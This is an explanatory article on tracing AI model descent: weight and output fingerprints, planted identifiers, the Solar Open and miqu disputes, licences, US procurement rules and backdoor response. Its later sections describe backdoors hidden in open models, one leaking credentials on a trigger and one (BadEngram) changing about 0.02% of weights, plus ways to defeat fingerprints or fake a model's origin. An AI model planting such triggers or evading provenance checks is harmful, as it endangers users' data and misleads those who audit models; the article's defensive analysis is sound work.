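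TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly in Tang and colleagues' main test. REEF, an earlier method that compares the hidden states themselves, classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related, partly because of a statistical bias. With 200 texts and 8,192 coordinates, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so in both models each text resembles only itself, and the usual formula counts this as agreement. The formula gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, which fell to 0.001 after a correction. But the corrected scores between seven independently trained models were still 0.61 to 0.80, probably because models trained on similar text learn similar representations.

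Methods that run the models on text also depend on who chooses the text. An attacker who knew TrFP's test texts could use fine-tuning to push the similarity towards −1, but it stayed above 0.5 when the texts were secret. Secrecy, however, could let a dishonest accuser search for texts that make unrelated models look alike. Zhang and colleagues did this to an older method, HuRef, and raised the similarity of Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%. An accuser could address both concerns by publishing a hash of the texts before getting access to the suspect model, then revealing the texts after the test.

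### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, the tool that accompanies its Model Provenance Constitution, works in two stages. It first compares the models' architecture specifications. If these don't settle the matter, it computes five signals from the weights:

- the geometric relationships between the vectors that represent different tokens
- the distribution of those vectors' lengths
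- the normalization weights
- the way the size of the weights varies across layers, much like Trace
- the cosine similarity of a sample of corresponding weights

The kit combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1 and uses 0.70 as the threshold. It also compares the models' vocabularies but leaves the result out of the score, because independently trained models often share a vocabulary.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, including quantized copies, and it misclassified four pairs. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or replacing the whole vocabulary. Presumably all four were related pairs, in which case the kit would have missed 7% of the related pairs and wrongly matched none of the unrelated ones.

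Fifty-six unrelated pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare enough for a search. A tool with a false-match rate of 1% would get through 56 pairs without an error more than half the time. The kit can also scan a model against a database of about 150 base models. At a rate of 1%, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match for a completely original model would be

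1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

A scan match is therefore a reason to look more closely, for example by comparing the weights directly, but it shouldn't be the basis for an accusation.

The first stage, which classifies models as related if their specifications are identical, is harder to defend. It conflicts with the Constitution's exclusion of independent reproductions, and Cisco's own announcement of the kit says that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. If a laboratory trained the same design twice from different random starting weights, the first stage could classify the two models as related without comparing their weights.

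The kit classified OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated. The pair went on to the second stage, probably because their specifications differ in some detail, such as the maximum text length. An independently trained model that reproduced the architecture exactly might be wrongly classified as related at the first stage. The kit could avoid this by reporting an identical architecture as "same design" and always running the second stage, which needs only an ordinary processor.

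### The Solar Open dispute

A public dispute in South Korea in January 2026 centred on a misleading similarity score. The Korean company Upstage had developed Solar Open 100B for a government programme in which five teams were competing to build national AI models. The models had to be trained from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry judges this by technical evidence such as random starting weights and a complete training record.

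On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he pointed to a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' normalization weights.

For normalization weights, a high cosine means very little. These weights are mostly positive and cluster around an average, and the shared average dominates the result. Take two lists:

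0.8, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9

1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8

The products add up to 4.00 and each list's squares add up to 4.10, so the cosine is 4.00/4.10, or 0.98. Subtracting the average of 1 from every number gives

−0.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1

0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2

and the cosine is now exactly zero. In general, two long independent lists with mean μ and standard deviation s have a cosine of about

μ² / (μ² + s²)

Two unrelated lists of numbers, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, would have a cosine of about 1/1.0324, or 0.97, so they can produce the figure in the accusation. Subtracting the mean from each list would bring the cosine to about zero, give or take 0.016 for lists of 4,096 numbers.

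Upstage responded the next day with a public session, streamed online, for about 70 people from industry and government. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Digital Today reports that he called the similarity a statistical illusion and said that only 41% of the entries in Solar's vocabulary were also in the other model's.

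Kim also argued, less convincingly, that the disputed weights were only 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different. The first figure is right. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 48 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 102.6 billion weights. With two normalization tensors per layer and one at the end, that makes about 397,000 normalization weights, or 0.0004% of the total. But this doesn't show that the remaining weights differ from GLM's. KoreaTechDesk misreads the 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched. Even such a small share would have been overwhelming evidence if all 397,000 weights had still matched after centring.

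Ko apologised on 3 January, saying he had gone public before doing further checks. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* acknowledges that the shared average can inflate the cosine. After centring, it found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM, and about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which is derived from GLM. The comparison with Phi, an independent model, gave 0.02. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, describes the dispute as ending with a public apology and technical verification.

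The original accusation lacked the comparison with INTELLECT and Phi, and a score means little until someone has computed it for pairs whose history is known. Upstage borrowed only design ideas from GLM. According to its technical report, it kept the arrangement of its model's experts (sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens) close to the arrangements in GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That isn't descent, because no trained weights passed from one model to the other.

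### Which model came first

Similarity between two models' weights doesn't show which model descends from the other, and adding a third model doesn't necessarily settle it. Suppose the distance between the weights of A and B is 3, between A and C it is 4, and between B and C it is 5. Because 3² + 4² = 5², the change from A to B is perpendicular to the change from A to C, which is roughly what two unrelated rounds of fine-tuning would produce. But the distances would be the same whether A was the parent of both B and C, the descent ran from B through A to C, or it ran from C through A to B.

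The common ancestor may also be missing. An investigator who has only B and C might conclude that one company copied the other, when both had fine-tuned a model that its developer never published or has since deleted.

Quantization discards information, so if a 16-bit model rounds exactly to the codes in a 4-bit file, the 16-bit model probably came first. But someone could fake this relationship by decoding the 4-bit file and adding small random amounts to the weights, keeping them within the ranges that round to the same codes. They could then present the result as the full-precision source and claim credit for somebody else's model. The fake would normally perform no better than the 4-bit file, which might expose it.

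Dated records, such as entries in a transparency log, are more reliable. Checkpoints from early in training help too, because somebody who copied the finished model wouldn't have them.

Weight fingerprints also miss models that contributed only through their outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested FuseLLM-7B, which started from Llama-2-7B's weights and also learned from the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its SELF distance was 0.44 from Llama-2-7B, but 56 from OpenLLaMA and 45 from MPT-7B, both as large as the distances between unrelated models.

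## Inferring descent from a model's outputs

Comparing weights requires both files, but an investigator may have only one or neither. Many companies offer a model only through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text. The investigator then has to infer descent from the models' outputs.

A quantized copy usually answers much like its source, but two models can also produce similar text because one was trained on the other's outputs or because their developers used similar data. A useful test therefore has to establish how much similarity to expect between unrelated models.

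### The miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Only quantized files were available, and nobody outside its developer had a full-precision source to hash, requantize or compare with the files.

People worked from other clues. VentureBeat reports that the upload specified the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral, and that one researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". A Hugging Face user wrote that the model mimicked Mistral's style very closely.

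But the same user thought miqu was a different model that somebody had fine-tuned on text from Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through an API. A leaked copy of Mistral Medium and a model fine-tuned on its text are about equally likely to write in its style, so similar style has a likelihood ratio near 1 between the two explanations. Test scores didn't help either. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu outperformed Mistral Medium in some early tests.

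Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. Users had guessed the right company from the prompt format, the name and the style, but they needed Mistral's confirmation to rule out a student model trained on its outputs. Comparing the weights with Llama 2's might have revealed the descent from Llama 2, but it couldn't have shown that Mistral was involved.

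### Testing for excess agreement

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test that needs only the ability to send prompts.

1. Generate some short random prompts, leaving out those with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. Send them to the suspect model, the candidate parent and several control models. The controls should have similar abilities to the candidate but must not be ancestors of the suspect.
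3. Look only at the first token of each reply. Compute the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the candidate, and the same share for each control.
4. For each control, test whether the candidate's agreement rate is higher by more than chance would explain.
5. Conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if the candidate beats every control.

The controls replace a fixed threshold. No single agreement rate would work for all models, because heavy fine-tuning lowers a descendant's agreement with its parent and some unrelated models often agree.

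Step 4 uses a z-test, which divides the gap between two rates by its typical random variation. If μ is the candidate's agreement rate, μᵢ is a control's, p is the average of the two and T is the number of prompts, then

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. This gives a z of 4 and a p-value of about 0.003%, meaning that if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the candidate's favour would occur about 3 times in 100,000. With only 500 prompts, the same gap gives a z of 1.6 and a p-value of 5.1%, just over the usual limit of 5%.

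Running many tests makes a false positive more likely, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The requirement to beat every control already provides much of this protection.

They tested the method on two collections of popular Hugging Face models, over 600 in total, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it found the parent of 80 to 90% of the derived models (recall). This measure of similarity leaves little room for better results, because the true parent had the highest agreement rate in only 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other.

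More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. With 100,000 prompts, a gap of one percentage point would give a z-score of almost 5, yet two models could easily differ that much in their resemblance to a third because of their training data. The 5% limit therefore accounts only for chance in which prompts the investigator drew, and isn't the probability of a false accusation.

The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. If the suspect model writes code and none of the controls do, any coding model will look like its parent. When the investigator already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%, because the test could then be wrong only by mistakenly picking that specific model.

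Nikolić and colleagues also found a way to use fewer queries. For each prompt, they generated 64 candidates and kept the one on which the known models' answers varied most. About 500 of these prompts worked as well as 3,000 random ones. The researchers did not test suspect models whose owners were trying to avoid detection.

### Finding several ancestors

A merged model has several parents, and a model fine-tuned twice has a parent and a grandparent. A test that returns only the closest candidate will miss the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* proposes a procedure that can return any number of ancestors, including none.

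The procedure measures how often each candidate disagrees with the suspect model, then tests whether all the candidates are equally far from it. It shuffles the scores among the candidates separately for each prompt to see what chance alone would produce. If the closest candidate stands out from the shuffled results, the procedure moves it to the set of likely ancestors and tests the rest again, stopping when no candidate stands out.

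For example, suppose five candidates disagree with the suspect on 50%, 58%, 70%, 70% and 70% of prompts. The procedure adds the first to the set of ancestors because its rate stands out from the rest. It then adds the one at 58%, which stands out among the remaining four. The last three are indistinguishable, so the procedure stops with two ancestors.

At the usual setting, the method guarantees that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor on the candidate list with a probability of at least 95%. This limits missed ancestors but not false ones, since returning the whole list would also satisfy it. By a second theorem, the set will eventually be exactly right, but only if every ancestor is clearly closer to the suspect than every other candidate is. Neither result covers ancestors missing from the list. The guarantee also doesn't help when later training has erased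 an ancestor's influence, because no number of prompts will distinguish that ancestor from an unrelated model.

The experiments used 100,000 prompts and 455 models with up to three billion weights. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both 96% of the time and returned a set of 2.1 models on average. Testing the candidates one at a time would produce far more false alarms because each comparison adds to the risk of a false match, as it does when Cisco's kit scans a database.

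The paper also proposes using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score", which a company could cite in its defence. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor on the list and was close to zero for the others. It separates the two groups well, but it is not the probability that a model is innocent, and a high value could mean that the investigator used too few prompts. If all candidates were equally far away, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, so the higher average suggests that the test's assumptions don't quite fit real models.

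### Prompts designed for one model

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about quantized files, because it reports tests on 230 models in GGUF format. The method uses about 300 prompts designed for one particular source model, rather than random prompts, and doesn't require modifying that model.

Each prompt begins with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". A search program then adds text until the source model gives one chosen word a slightly higher probability than another, and gives both a much higher probability than everything else. There is no particular reason for an unrelated model to rank the two words in the same order. If it picked between them at random, it would agree with the source on about 150 of the 300 pairs, give or take 9. But unrelated models can agree more often than that, so Hu and colleagues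 set the threshold by testing some.

The method used only the text of the replies and found between 81% and 98% of the quantized descendants, depending on the source model. It wrongly matched at most 1.2% of the quantized models that came from other sources. Two earlier methods, TRAP and LLMmap, each wrongly matched more than half of such models when the source was Llama 3 8B.

Designing the prompts took about 60 hours on one graphics card. A text-only check requires 30,000 queries, because the investigator must send each prompt about 100 times to see which word the suspect model outputs most often. If the API returns token probabilities, 300 queries are enough. Hu and colleagues found that most of the fine-tuned descendants the method missed had lost much of their general ability. The missed descendants of Mistral 7B, for instance, scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests.

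Other behavioural fingerprints don't survive quantization. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, gives a model the same token twice and records the model's most probable next token. A map built by repeating this for thousands of tokens identified a model's family correctly 83% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

The map changed little at 8 bits but collapsed at 4.

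| Compared with the full-precision model | Share of tokens with the same continuation |
|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 90% |
| Separately trained model, same text with duplicates removed | 64% |
| 4-bit copy, one scale for every 128 inputs | 18% |
| 4-bit copy, one scale for each row of weights | 1% |

By this measure, a 4-bit copy looks less like its source than a separately trained model does, probably because many of the top continuations are almost tied and small rounding errors change which one ranks first. Even switching from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 changed between 2% and 80% of the answers, depending on the model. Ignoring near-ties made the map more stable but also removed the differences between models. Vera Zúñiga used simple rounding and did not test published quantized files, so methods such as GPTQ might do better. Still, a fingerprint that works on 8-bit files may not work on 4-bit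 ones.

### Identifiers planted before release

A developer can also train a model to carry a hidden identifier, then look for that identifier in a suspect model's replies. This works only if the developer marked the original model before releasing it.

Early methods used secret question-and-answer pairs. In 2024, Microsoft researchers introduced a version called Chain & Hash, which Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe. The developer writes ten unusual questions and a list of 256 possible answers. For each question qᵢ, the position of its answer in the list is

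SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ all questions ‖ all answers) mod 256

The developer then fine-tunes the model to give those answers. The hash stops the developer from choosing the answers freely, so a claimant can't copy a suspect model's outputs and present them as the expected answers. Two correct answers out of ten are enough for a match. An unmarked model that gives each expected answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will pass about once in 22,000 tries. Quantization to 8 bits reduced the probability of the expected answers by less than 2.5 percentage points.

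Planted identifiers can also show which of two models came first. Suppose company P marks and releases a model, company A fine-tunes it and adds its own mark, and a third company copies A's version. The copy contains both marks. P can prove its mark is older by showing that A's version also contains it.

Secret pairs depend on the model reproducing a few exact answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) instead spreads a weaker signal over a large amount of text. A secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens in the vocabulary count as "green". The developer trains the model to use green tokens slightly more often, but only on one subject or in one language, such as French. To check a suspect model, the developer asks it questions in French and counts the green tokens in its answers.

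Suppose 25% of tokens would normally be green and the model's share is 26%. Ignoring a correction for repeated text, n tokens give

z = (0.26 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

A single 200-token reply gives a z of 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance, but a thousand such replies give a z of 10, which is overwhelming evidence of the watermark. Further training or quantization may weaken the signal, but the developer can compensate by asking more questions. Gloaguen and colleagues tested three models with one to eight billion weights and detected the watermark every time after 8-bit quantization, 4-bit quantization and several kinds of fine-tuning.

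Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, use error correction instead. Their method, SimPrint, turns an eight-byte identifier into 24 bytes, or 192 bits, and assigns each bit to an ordinary question with two reasonable answers. About half of the questions keep the model's natural answer, and the developer edits the model to change the rest. With e wrong bytes and r unreadable ones, the developer can recover the identifier if

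2e + r ≤ 16

so up to eight bytes can be wrong. This tolerates less damage than it might seem, because one wrong bit spoils a whole byte. If 97% of the bits are right and the errors are independent, about five bytes will be wrong. If 91% are right, about 13 will be. In the experiments, recovery succeeded at 96.9% and failed at 90.6%, as this calculation predicts.

Hong and colleagues also compared SimPrint with older methods. The table shows success rates in percent for Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in that order. Instructional Fingerprinting is an early method based on secret pairs.

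| Method | Unmodified | 8-bit | 4-bit | Fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100, 100, 100 | 70, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 80, 0, 0 |
| Watermark in one subject or language | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| SimPrint | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

The watermark also failed whenever Hong and colleagues merged the marked model with another, while SimPrint survived. But Hong's and Gloaguen's teams each report perfect scores for their own method and failures for their rivals'. They also disagree about Instructional Fingerprinting, which survived 4-bit quantization in all of Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. The teams used different models and quantization software, which may explain the disagreement. An independent comparison on popular GGUF formats would be more convincing.

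Planted identifiers can be removed or imitated, so neither a missing nor a matching one is conclusive by itself. To make false claims harder, Hong and colleagues have the owner register a hash of the identifier and the secret key with a timestamping service before releasing the model. Without this step, someone could query a model first and then choose a key that makes its answers spell out their name.

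### Searching a large catalogue

A sharing platform might want to find all descendants of a model with a known backdoor. Suppose it has 10,000 candidates, of which 20 are true descendants. A test that finds 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models gives

20 × 0.90 = 18 true matches

9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only about 15% of the flagged models are descendants, even though the test is fairly accurate. A match has a likelihood ratio of 90, but the odds before the test were 1 to 499. If an investigator already thought a product had a 50% chance of being a descendant, a match would raise that probability to 99%.

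The 90 to 95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues report wouldn't carry over to such a search, because precision depends on how many of the tested models are true descendants. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 16 true matches and one false alarm, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two output tests could easily make the same error, for instance about a model trained on the source's text. If the platform holds the flagged models' files, comparing their weights is a better second step.

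A single test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02% for 90% of its matches to be genuine. Demonstrating that rate would require running the test on about 15,000 unrelated models without a false positive, far more models than existing studies have used.

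## What licences, procurement rules and incident response can ask for

Whether a 1% false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what people do after a match. If p is the probability that a file descends from a certain model, F is the cost of acting on a false match and M is the cost of missing a true one, then acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation would harm a licensor ten times as much as an undetected breach, the licensor should be at least 91% sure before accusing anyone. If missing a backdoored copy would harm a security team fifty times as much as needlessly taking a clean one offline, the team should take a file offline once it is 2% likely to be a backdoored copy. At an estimated probability of 30%, the security team should isolate the file, while the licensor should keep investigating.

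| Question | Evidence that answers it | Who can produce it | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a licence's duty carry over to this copy? | the licence's wording, and a rebuild or weight comparison | the licensor, with access to the file | a false accusation |
| May a buyer who excludes certain developers use it? | the rule's definition of origin, and records of the model's ancestors | the vendor, with checks by the buyer | depends on the purpose of the rule |
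| Does a flaw in an ancestor affect it? | any sign of descent, then a test for the flaw | the security team or the sharing platform | a missed copy |
| Is it the model that somebody evaluated? | the hash of the tested file | the evaluator | a wrong "yes" |

A file hash fully answers only the last question, and only if the evaluator tested the quantized file itself.

### Licences

Licences differ in what they count as a derivative. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open-weight models, requires anyone who redistributes a modified version to pass on the licence and keep certain notices. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has similar requirements, and also requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Google's terms for Gemma 3 count a model as a derivative if it was trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Cisco's Model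 Provenance Constitution doesn't count training on synthetic data as descent, so a model could be a Gemma derivative under Google's terms and unrelated to Gemma under Cisco's definition.

Quantized copies are simpler because they contain a modified version of the original weights. The remaining uncertainty is mostly legal, since courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a licensor may have to rely on contracts, which mainly bind people who accepted the terms. A user who downloads the GGUF file may not have accepted them, even if the quantizer did when downloading the source.

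A licensor who has the suspect file can compare the file's weights with those of its own model and several close relatives. If the suspect model is available only through an API, tests of its outputs can justify a request for the weights, but they are weak grounds for a public accusation. A user who wants to know which licence applies can often rely on the quantizer's description, since quantizers have little reason to invent a restriction.

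*Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide for companies, warns that self-hosted open-weight models may come without the indemnities that many hosted services offer. A company that overlooks a licence duty may therefore have to pay for its own mistake, so it should investigate a possible breach at a much lower probability than the licensor needs to make an accusation.

### The Constitution's standard of proof

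The Constitution also specifies what evidence is good enough to call two models related. Cisco accepts three kinds:

- official documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent model and the method of derivation
- verification of the weights, through matching hashes, a layer-by-layer comparison or a script that reproduces the derivation
- third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited

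Similar architectures and names are not enough to link two models. When a link is in doubt, the Constitution classifies the models as unrelated. Cisco argues that a false link has immediate consequences, such as a licensing accusation or an incident notice, while later reviews and audits will catch a missed link.

This is a sensible default for accusations, but the standard handles quantized files unevenly. A quantizer's unsigned, unchecked sentence on a model card could pass as official documentation. Chang and colleagues write that under the Constitution, statistical similarity between weights can't establish a link on its own. Yet a cosine similarity of 0.997 in every large tensor is far stronger evidence than a model card, and it is hard to see how it differs from the "layer-by-layer comparison" that the standard accepts.

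The standard would work better if it rated evidence by its error rate. An investigator could report the similarity score, the highest score among unrelated models, and the number of unrelated models tested. "Widely cited" is a poor substitute, because a mistaken accusation can also attract many citations.

### Excluding developers by country

Some buyers refuse models from certain countries. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, revised its rules on this twice in 2026. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that this draft prohibited AI components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities. The ban covered foreign open-source model components,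 according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. It would therefore presumably have excluded a quantized copy of Alibaba's Qwen, even on an American server.

In June, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" models that meet certain criteria. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the developer and operator had to be incorporated in the United States, and no entity under an adversary government's influence could have developed the core model. Incidental foreign components were acceptable.

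The final clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model will receive or produce government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must maximize their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States. They must also investigate and disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request.

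The clause distinguishes fully open models, which have public weights, code and training data, from open-weight models, which have public weights but not the corresponding code and data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to subcontractors for fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. A contractor who uses a 4-bit copy of a fully open model would therefore need evidence of where the copy came from to rely on the exception.

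The contractor probably can't get that evidence from the quantizer through the contract. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. Someone who uploaded a GGUF file to Hugging Face doesn't handle that data. The contractor will have to rely on its own investigation, and a file hash can show only that the file in use is the one the contractor investigated.

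Other US limits name particular developers. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems. Texas has banned the DeepSeek app from state-issued devices since January 2025. An app ban doesn't clearly cover a quantized copy of DeepSeek's weights running in other software. The Defense Department rule more plausibly does, but to enforce it on renamed or quantized files, the department would have to compare the files' weights with DeepSeek's releases.

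A model that an American company builds on Chinese weights is harder to classify. Help Net Security gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese startup. Whether such a model counts as "developed" in the United States depends on whether the word refers to the last company to train it or to everyone who contributed weights.

### The Nemotron and Qwen study

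NVIDIA's Nemotron family contains many such models. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, studied how visible the models' Qwen ancestry remains after NVIDIA trains them further and releases them under its own name. Both firms have an interest in the answer, since each develops one of the two methods in the study. Cisco's is the Model Provenance Kit, and the company also sells AI security products.

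Chang and colleagues separate six kinds of information about a model's supply chain:

- the organisations that develop, license or distribute it
- the chain of weights it descends from
- the sources of its data
- other models that influenced its training, for example by generating data
- the people who host it, update it or otherwise control it
- its behaviour

A rule about foreign models could be aimed at any of these. If the worry is that a foreign company could read prompts or switch off the service, the rule should address who hosts and updates the model. A Qwen file on a buyer's own offline server sends nothing to Alibaba. Inherited backdoors depend on the model's weights and training, so an American publisher's name offers little reassurance. A sanction against a company can depend on who the company is, without any technical evidence.

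The study used two methods. Cisco's kit compared the weights of 184 models. VAIL compared the behaviour of 1,159 models by running each on fixed input tokens, approximating the way it turns them into output scores with a linear function, and recording the sizes of that function's eigenvalues. For every Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues then counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours, using the closest 15 by weights and the closest 100 by behaviour. They calculated

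enrichment = Qwen's share of the neighbours / Qwen's share of the catalogue

A value of 1 means that Qwen models are no more common among the neighbours than in the catalogue. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals where the study reports them.

| Nemotron models | By weights (Cisco) | By behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| With documented Qwen ancestry | 1.74 (1.46 to 2.02) | 1.89 (1.53 to 2.24) |
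| Built on Meta's Llama | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| All | 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56) | 1.46 (1.15 to 1.76) |

None of Google's models has documented Qwen ancestry, so they serve as a comparison. Their enrichment for Qwen was 0.81 by weights and 1.00 by behaviour, so Qwen's large share of the catalogues doesn't explain the result. Nemotron models with NVIDIA's own weights fell between the Qwen-based and Llama-based ones under both methods. When Chang and colleagues randomly reassigned the scores among the three groups 100,000 times, they got an ordering at least this strong once for behaviour and never for weights.

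An average enrichment of 1.74 means that about three of a model's 15 nearest neighbours were Qwen models, instead of the expected two. But the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both among Nemotron models with Qwen weights and among those with NVIDIA's own, so counting neighbours cannot determine whether a particular model descends from Qwen.

Chang and colleagues also took the family history from NVIDIA's documentation and checked whether the fingerprints matched it, so the study didn't discover any ancestry. They acknowledge that the documentation may be incomplete and that similar data or training goals can make models resemble each other. The intervals are probably too narrow, because both catalogues are hand-picked and several Nemotron models are versions of one another.

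For procurement, the study supports combining disclosure with technical checks. A buyer could require the vendor to list every base model, merged model and teacher, along with anyone who can update the system. The buyer could then compare the weights with those of the listed base models and of models from excluded developers. An unexplained match would be a reason to question the vendor. The rule has to state whether training on an excluded model's outputs counts as using that model, because comparing weights will usually miss it.

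### Tracing a dangerous flaw

After a backdoor is found in a popular model, treating possible copies as unrelated is risky. Cisco's argument for that default assumes that a later check will catch a missed link, but backdoors can stay inactive through ordinary use and testing. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model encountered the trigger inside a coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials. The researchers concluded that almost nothing companies currently run would detect such a backdoor.

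A security team should therefore treat uncertain copies as possibly affected. In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 candidates, a test flagged 118 models, of which 18 were true descendants. Each flagged model had about a 15% chance of being a descendant, which is far too low for a licensing accusation but well above the security team's 2% threshold. It would make sense to suspend all 118 until somebody has compared their weights. If missing a backdoored copy does fifty times as much harm as suspending a clean one, suspending them all would prevent 900 units of harm and cause 100.

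A registry could avoid wrongly calling 100 unrelated models descendants by using three labels: "related", "unrelated" and "undetermined". Each organisation could then decide what to do about the undetermined models. With only the first two labels, a model that nobody has examined looks the same as one that passed a careful test.

Descent also doesn't prove that a copy has the flaw. If an attacker has uploaded a modified version of Qwen, every ordinary Qwen copy will look closely related to it, although nearly all of them are clean. The team has to find out whether a copy is closer to the modified version or to Alibaba's original, and the difference can be small. Help Net Security also reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights, in an attack called BadEngram. A similarity score averaged over the whole model would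 hardly change, so the team should look at the affected tensors separately.

A good first step is to search for exact hashes, which is fast and almost never produces a false match. The team can then search declared base models and compare the weights of any files that neither search matched. Finally, it should test the suspected copies for the flaw itself, because quantization could weaken a backdoor or leave it intact.

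### The model that somebody evaluated

Safety reports usually describe a full-precision model, while the buyer may run a 4-bit copy. On 16 October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that addresses this kind of gap. Help Net Security summarises its advice as "establish provenance before behavior". Companies should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that they have the file the developer published, because testing cannot show what a file is. If there is no signature, they should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

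The order is right, because a company that tests an unknown file and sees it behave well still doesn't know whether anyone has added a rare trigger. But the advice leaves a large gap for third-party quantized files. The developer's signature covers only the full-precision source, so almost every popular GGUF file would be labelled an open risk. A file that independent people have reproduced bit for bit would get the same label as an anonymous upload, while a quantizer could remove the label by signing the file.

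The simplest solution for a company is to make its own quantized copy. It can verify the developer's signature on the source weights, quantize them with a recorded recipe, and sign the result. The download is larger, but removing an unknown person from the chain is worth it. If the developer doesn't sign the source weights, a hash from the developer's own site is the next best reference.

The company still has to test the result. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that in December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a suite of evaluations developed with Microsoft and others. If the company ran such tests on the quantized file and published the file's hash with the results, others could confirm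 that they have the file that was tested.

According to the same article, NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue, so it would then own both a signing system and the platform with most of the unsigned quantized files. Hugging Face could offer to quantize models on its own servers and sign a record of each step, which would answer most questions about the provenance of new files.

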